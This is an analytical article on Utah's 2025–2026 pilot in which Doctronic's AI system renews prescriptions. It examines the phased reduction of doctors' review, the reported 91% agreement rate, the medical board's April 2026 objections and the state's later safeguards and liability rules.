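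Otherwise, the system asks the patient why she takes the medicine and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It then recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the request to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The patient can ask for a human at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer the renewal to a Doctronic doctor.

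Apart from the pharmacy records, almost all of the system's information about the patient's health comes from her own answers. If a blood test last month showed that her kidneys were failing and nobody has told her, a doctor who reads the system's notes will not find out either.

### Three phases of review

The parties signed the agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025, more than two months before the state announced it. It runs for 12 months and reduces the doctors' role in three phases.

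| Phase | Patients, as first agreed | Doctors' review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests approved, agreement between doctors and AI, technical success |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

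Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two. That conflicts with the agreement, which requires doctors to review every renewal in that phase.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure but sets no targets. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an AI tool in a Utah pilot ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate before it moves to lighter monitoring. Because the signed contract did not set that rate, officials could have accepted 80% or insisted on 99%. None of the measures is an error rate. A doctor and the system can agree on a renewal that harms the patient, and Doctronic has to report the harm only if it finds out.

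In phase one, the reviewer must be a doctor licensed in Utah. For the later phases, the agreement requires only "licensed physicians". It doesn't require experience with the condition, so a dermatologist could approve a heart medicine. It also doesn't require Doctronic to test its reviewers by planting errors for them to catch.

The licensing division also agreed not to discipline a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber, and who relies on the AI system without dealing with the patient directly. The division has thus promised not to enforce some of the licensing standards for responsible professionals against this doctor, although the office's FAQ may be literally correct in telling patients that the standards themselves are unchanged. The promise may not protect a doctor who reviews a renewal carelessly in phase one, because she has done more than serve as the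 named prescriber. It matters more later, when renewals go out before anyone has checked them and the named doctor has less to fear from a bad one, although patients can still sue.

The office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office can ask for a plan to correct the failure, and the agreement becomes void if the plan is inadequate. Officials can therefore act on almost any problem, but no error rate or type of injury automatically stops the system or requires them to act.

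### How the state counts the first 250

Published accounts differ on when doctors stop reviewing renewals before release. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (JAMA Health Forum, 2026) puts the cutoff after the first 250 patients, while JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* puts it after the first 250 renewals in each drug class.

The signed agreement set the limit at 250 patients in total, but the office later changed it. According to the FAQ, each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The FAQ describes the old limit as 250 prescriptions, but the agreement counted patients, who can each have several prescriptions.

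The change is an improvement. The original list had 192 medicines, so 250 prescriptions would have averaged little more than one per medicine. The system could have reached phase two before a doctor had reviewed any renewals of a blood thinner.

The list sorts the medicines into nine classes, one of which contains five drugs that prevent blood clots. If the new groups match those classes, doctors will review 250 prescriptions for these five drugs combined, and 2,250 overall, before the whole list reaches phase two. Even if they find no errors in those 250, the true error rate could still be about 1.2%, or higher if they missed some.

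### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from phase one. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

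A second doctor then reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information, according to Fierce Healthcare. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors thought the renewal was appropriate. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Requests out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, but the second thought the renewal appropriate | 43 |
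| Neither doctor thought the renewal appropriate on the information available | 22 |
| AI passed the request to a doctor, who agreed that it should | 193 |
| AI passed the request to a doctor, who thought it overcautious | 87 |

The first doctor therefore agreed with the system on about 85% of all requests. Most of the disagreements were not clear errors by the AI. A doctor who asks for a recent blood test may renew the prescription once she has seen the result, and an unnecessary referral usually takes up only some of the patient's time.

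The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because the second doctors saw only the cases a colleague had questioned. If they had also reviewed some of the 655 approvals, they would probably have questioned a few. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, reports that the doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring about the system's judgement, but it also shows that one doctor's agreement is an uncertain test of whether a renewal is right.

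Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, but Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The true rate could plausibly be 84% to 95% if the 91% came from 100 recommendations, or 89% to 93% if it came from 1,000. At launch, Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of Utah patients might use the system in its first year.

The doctors worked for Doctronic, which needs a high agreement rate to expand the service. A high rate can't show whether they were scrupulous. They also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered, so they could easily miss a symptom it had not asked about.

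About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its system and its doctors above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited.

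Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests, now that doctors have found some of its referrals overcautious. The AI office said it was in no hurry for this change. Tuning would also weaken the evidence, because the 91% figure comes from a system that referred more than a quarter of its cases to a doctor. The retuned system would recommend renewal in some of those cases, which are probably the harder ones.

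### The company's earlier figure of 99.2%

Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a study, co-written by both of the company's founders, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) dates the study to July 2025 and reports that it impressed Utah's commerce department.

The 99.2% and the 91% come from different tasks. The study compared the AI with clinicians in 500 remote urgent-care appointments, where a typical patient might have a sore throat or a rash. Whether a patient should stay on a blood-pressure tablet for another 90 days depends more on their history and test results. The two figures also measure different things, because the AI's plan could align with the clinician's even if the clinician would not have approved it on the AI's notes alone.

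The study's other results suggest that treatment plans could align quite easily. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of the 500 cases and differed in about 95, but the treatment plans failed to align in only four. So in at least 91 cases, the AI and the clinician named different leading conditions and still had matching plans. This can be sensible, since rest and fluids suit many infections, but it makes the 99.2% alignment rate a poor guide to how often the AI would be right about a drug for which the diagnosis matters.

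### The dispute of April 2026

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state a letter asking it to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

The board argued on medical grounds that every refill needs a fresh assessment, because the dose may need changing, the patient may have side effects, or a new medicine may interact with the old one. Without an assessment, a patient could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also accused the state of letting financial motives override patient safety.

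The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the licensing division replied that the pilot was already operating safely because a licensed doctor still reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state had no financial interest in the result. They invited the board to examine the data with them, but objected that it should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

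The state's argument about the immediate danger was stronger than the board's. The board's letter cited no injured patient, and suspending phase one would have protected patients only from errors that the reviewing doctors missed. But state officials did not estimate how many errors the doctors might miss. In Biro's study, doctors also reviewed every draft before sending it, and they missed two-thirds of the wrong ones.

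The refusal also left much of the board's objection unanswered. The board's fear that patients would go without a fresh assessment applies mainly to phases two and three, and the pilot is meant to find out whether the system can safely reach those phases. Officials could have met much of the objection without stopping the service by promising not to begin phase two until the board had examined the evidence.

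The board compared the AI system with a careful doctor. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. A system that asks every patient about side effects may be an improvement on a busy doctor who approves 50 requests at the end of the day. Nobody has yet compared the two directly in the pilot.

Other groups shared the board's concerns. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, told the AI office in May that treating renewals as low-risk administrative work was unsafe. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

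### The office's proposals of May 2026

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) answered some of these criticisms in a memorandum of 6 May. It began with patient records. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has collected, but a full medical record may also contain blood tests, new diagnoses and a note that a hospital doctor has stopped a drug. The office considered three options:

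- **A:** Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it had retrieved the patient's record or the patient had agreed to a free video appointment.
- **B:** Doctronic would recommend one of these steps on the first or second visit. A patient could decline, but the company would record why.
- **C:** Nothing would change.

The office chose B because it feared that A would shut out many of the patients the pilot was meant to help. It estimated that 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary-care provider. Pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill using only their own records. The memorandum also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year from not taking their medicines as prescribed.

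These are good reasons to avoid an absolute rule. But the office also reasoned that records would add little safety, partly because doctors review every renewal in phase one. That reason no longer applies in phase two. According to the memorandum itself, long-term records matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. It would make more sense to allow option B while doctors review each renewal beforehand, and to require records for riskier medicines once that review ends.

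The office went some way towards this by proposing extra rules for particular drugs.

| Medicine | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar drugs for irregular heartbeat | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned operations before every refill; require current laboratory results, a doctor's visit at about 90 days and a doctor's review twice a year after that |
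| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | Never renew a short course automatically; for long-term prednisone, require a doctor's visit at 60 days and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, which makes the body shed water | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at 90 days |

In defending option B, the office wrote in the memorandum that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. A few pages later, it contradicted this by asking for laboratory results for apixaban and chlorthalidone, which were both on the list. It also left ticagrelor out of the bleeding rules, although that drug was on the list and prevents clots.

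The third set of proposals concerned Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship. The terms also capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, so a patient who had a stroke after a bad renewal might have recovered only $200. The office wanted Doctronic to delete the malpractice waiver and exempt renewals under the pilot from the other two terms.

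Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers its AI. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello said it was unclear whether the company would bear the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, because few patients have brought such claims and the courts haven't settled the question.

The state has adopted at least some of the proposals. According to the FAQ, it has removed flecainide and butalbital (a sedative in some headache tablets) from the list. Companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must have insurance that covers AI or be able to pay claims themselves. The slides for the medical board also mention better requirements for patient records, but give no details.

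### The pilot in late 2026

Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026. According to the FAQ, any continuation requires a decision by the office. It is unclear whether the office has made one. The FAQ still listed Doctronic among the state's refill pilots that month.

The AI office has begun an independent review of the results, which so far rest on the judgement of Doctronic's own doctors. The slides describe the review as "third-party validation of reported data". If the evaluators only confirm that Doctronic counted correctly, they will show that its doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations, but not whether the doctors were right. To find out, the state would need a second review of a random sample, by reviewers who see the patients' full records but not the AI's recommendation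 or the first doctor's decision.

The medical board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on new proposals. Outside evaluators will also check new proposals before the state approves them. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the office has signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test AI tools and report back.

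Mello had warned that once a state accepts an AI system, the supplier may extend it with less scrutiny than it first received. Doctronic hopes to add more medicines, and in October the state approved three health pilots by other companies. Vaidya (2026) points out in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that these pilots could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review.

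ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot that goes further than Doctronic's, in which a system from Nolla Health can issue a patient's first prescription for acne. Doctors will approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, they will review prescriptions daily after the system has issued them, and then they will check a weekly sample. Nolla's system can therefore act alone after fewer patients than Doctronic's, even though it makes a diagnosis and Doctronic's relies on one a doctor has already made. The lower number is easier to defend because Nolla's system can prescribe only creams and other skin treatments from a pre-approved list, and a mistake with one of these is much less likely to kill someone than a mistake with a blood thinner.
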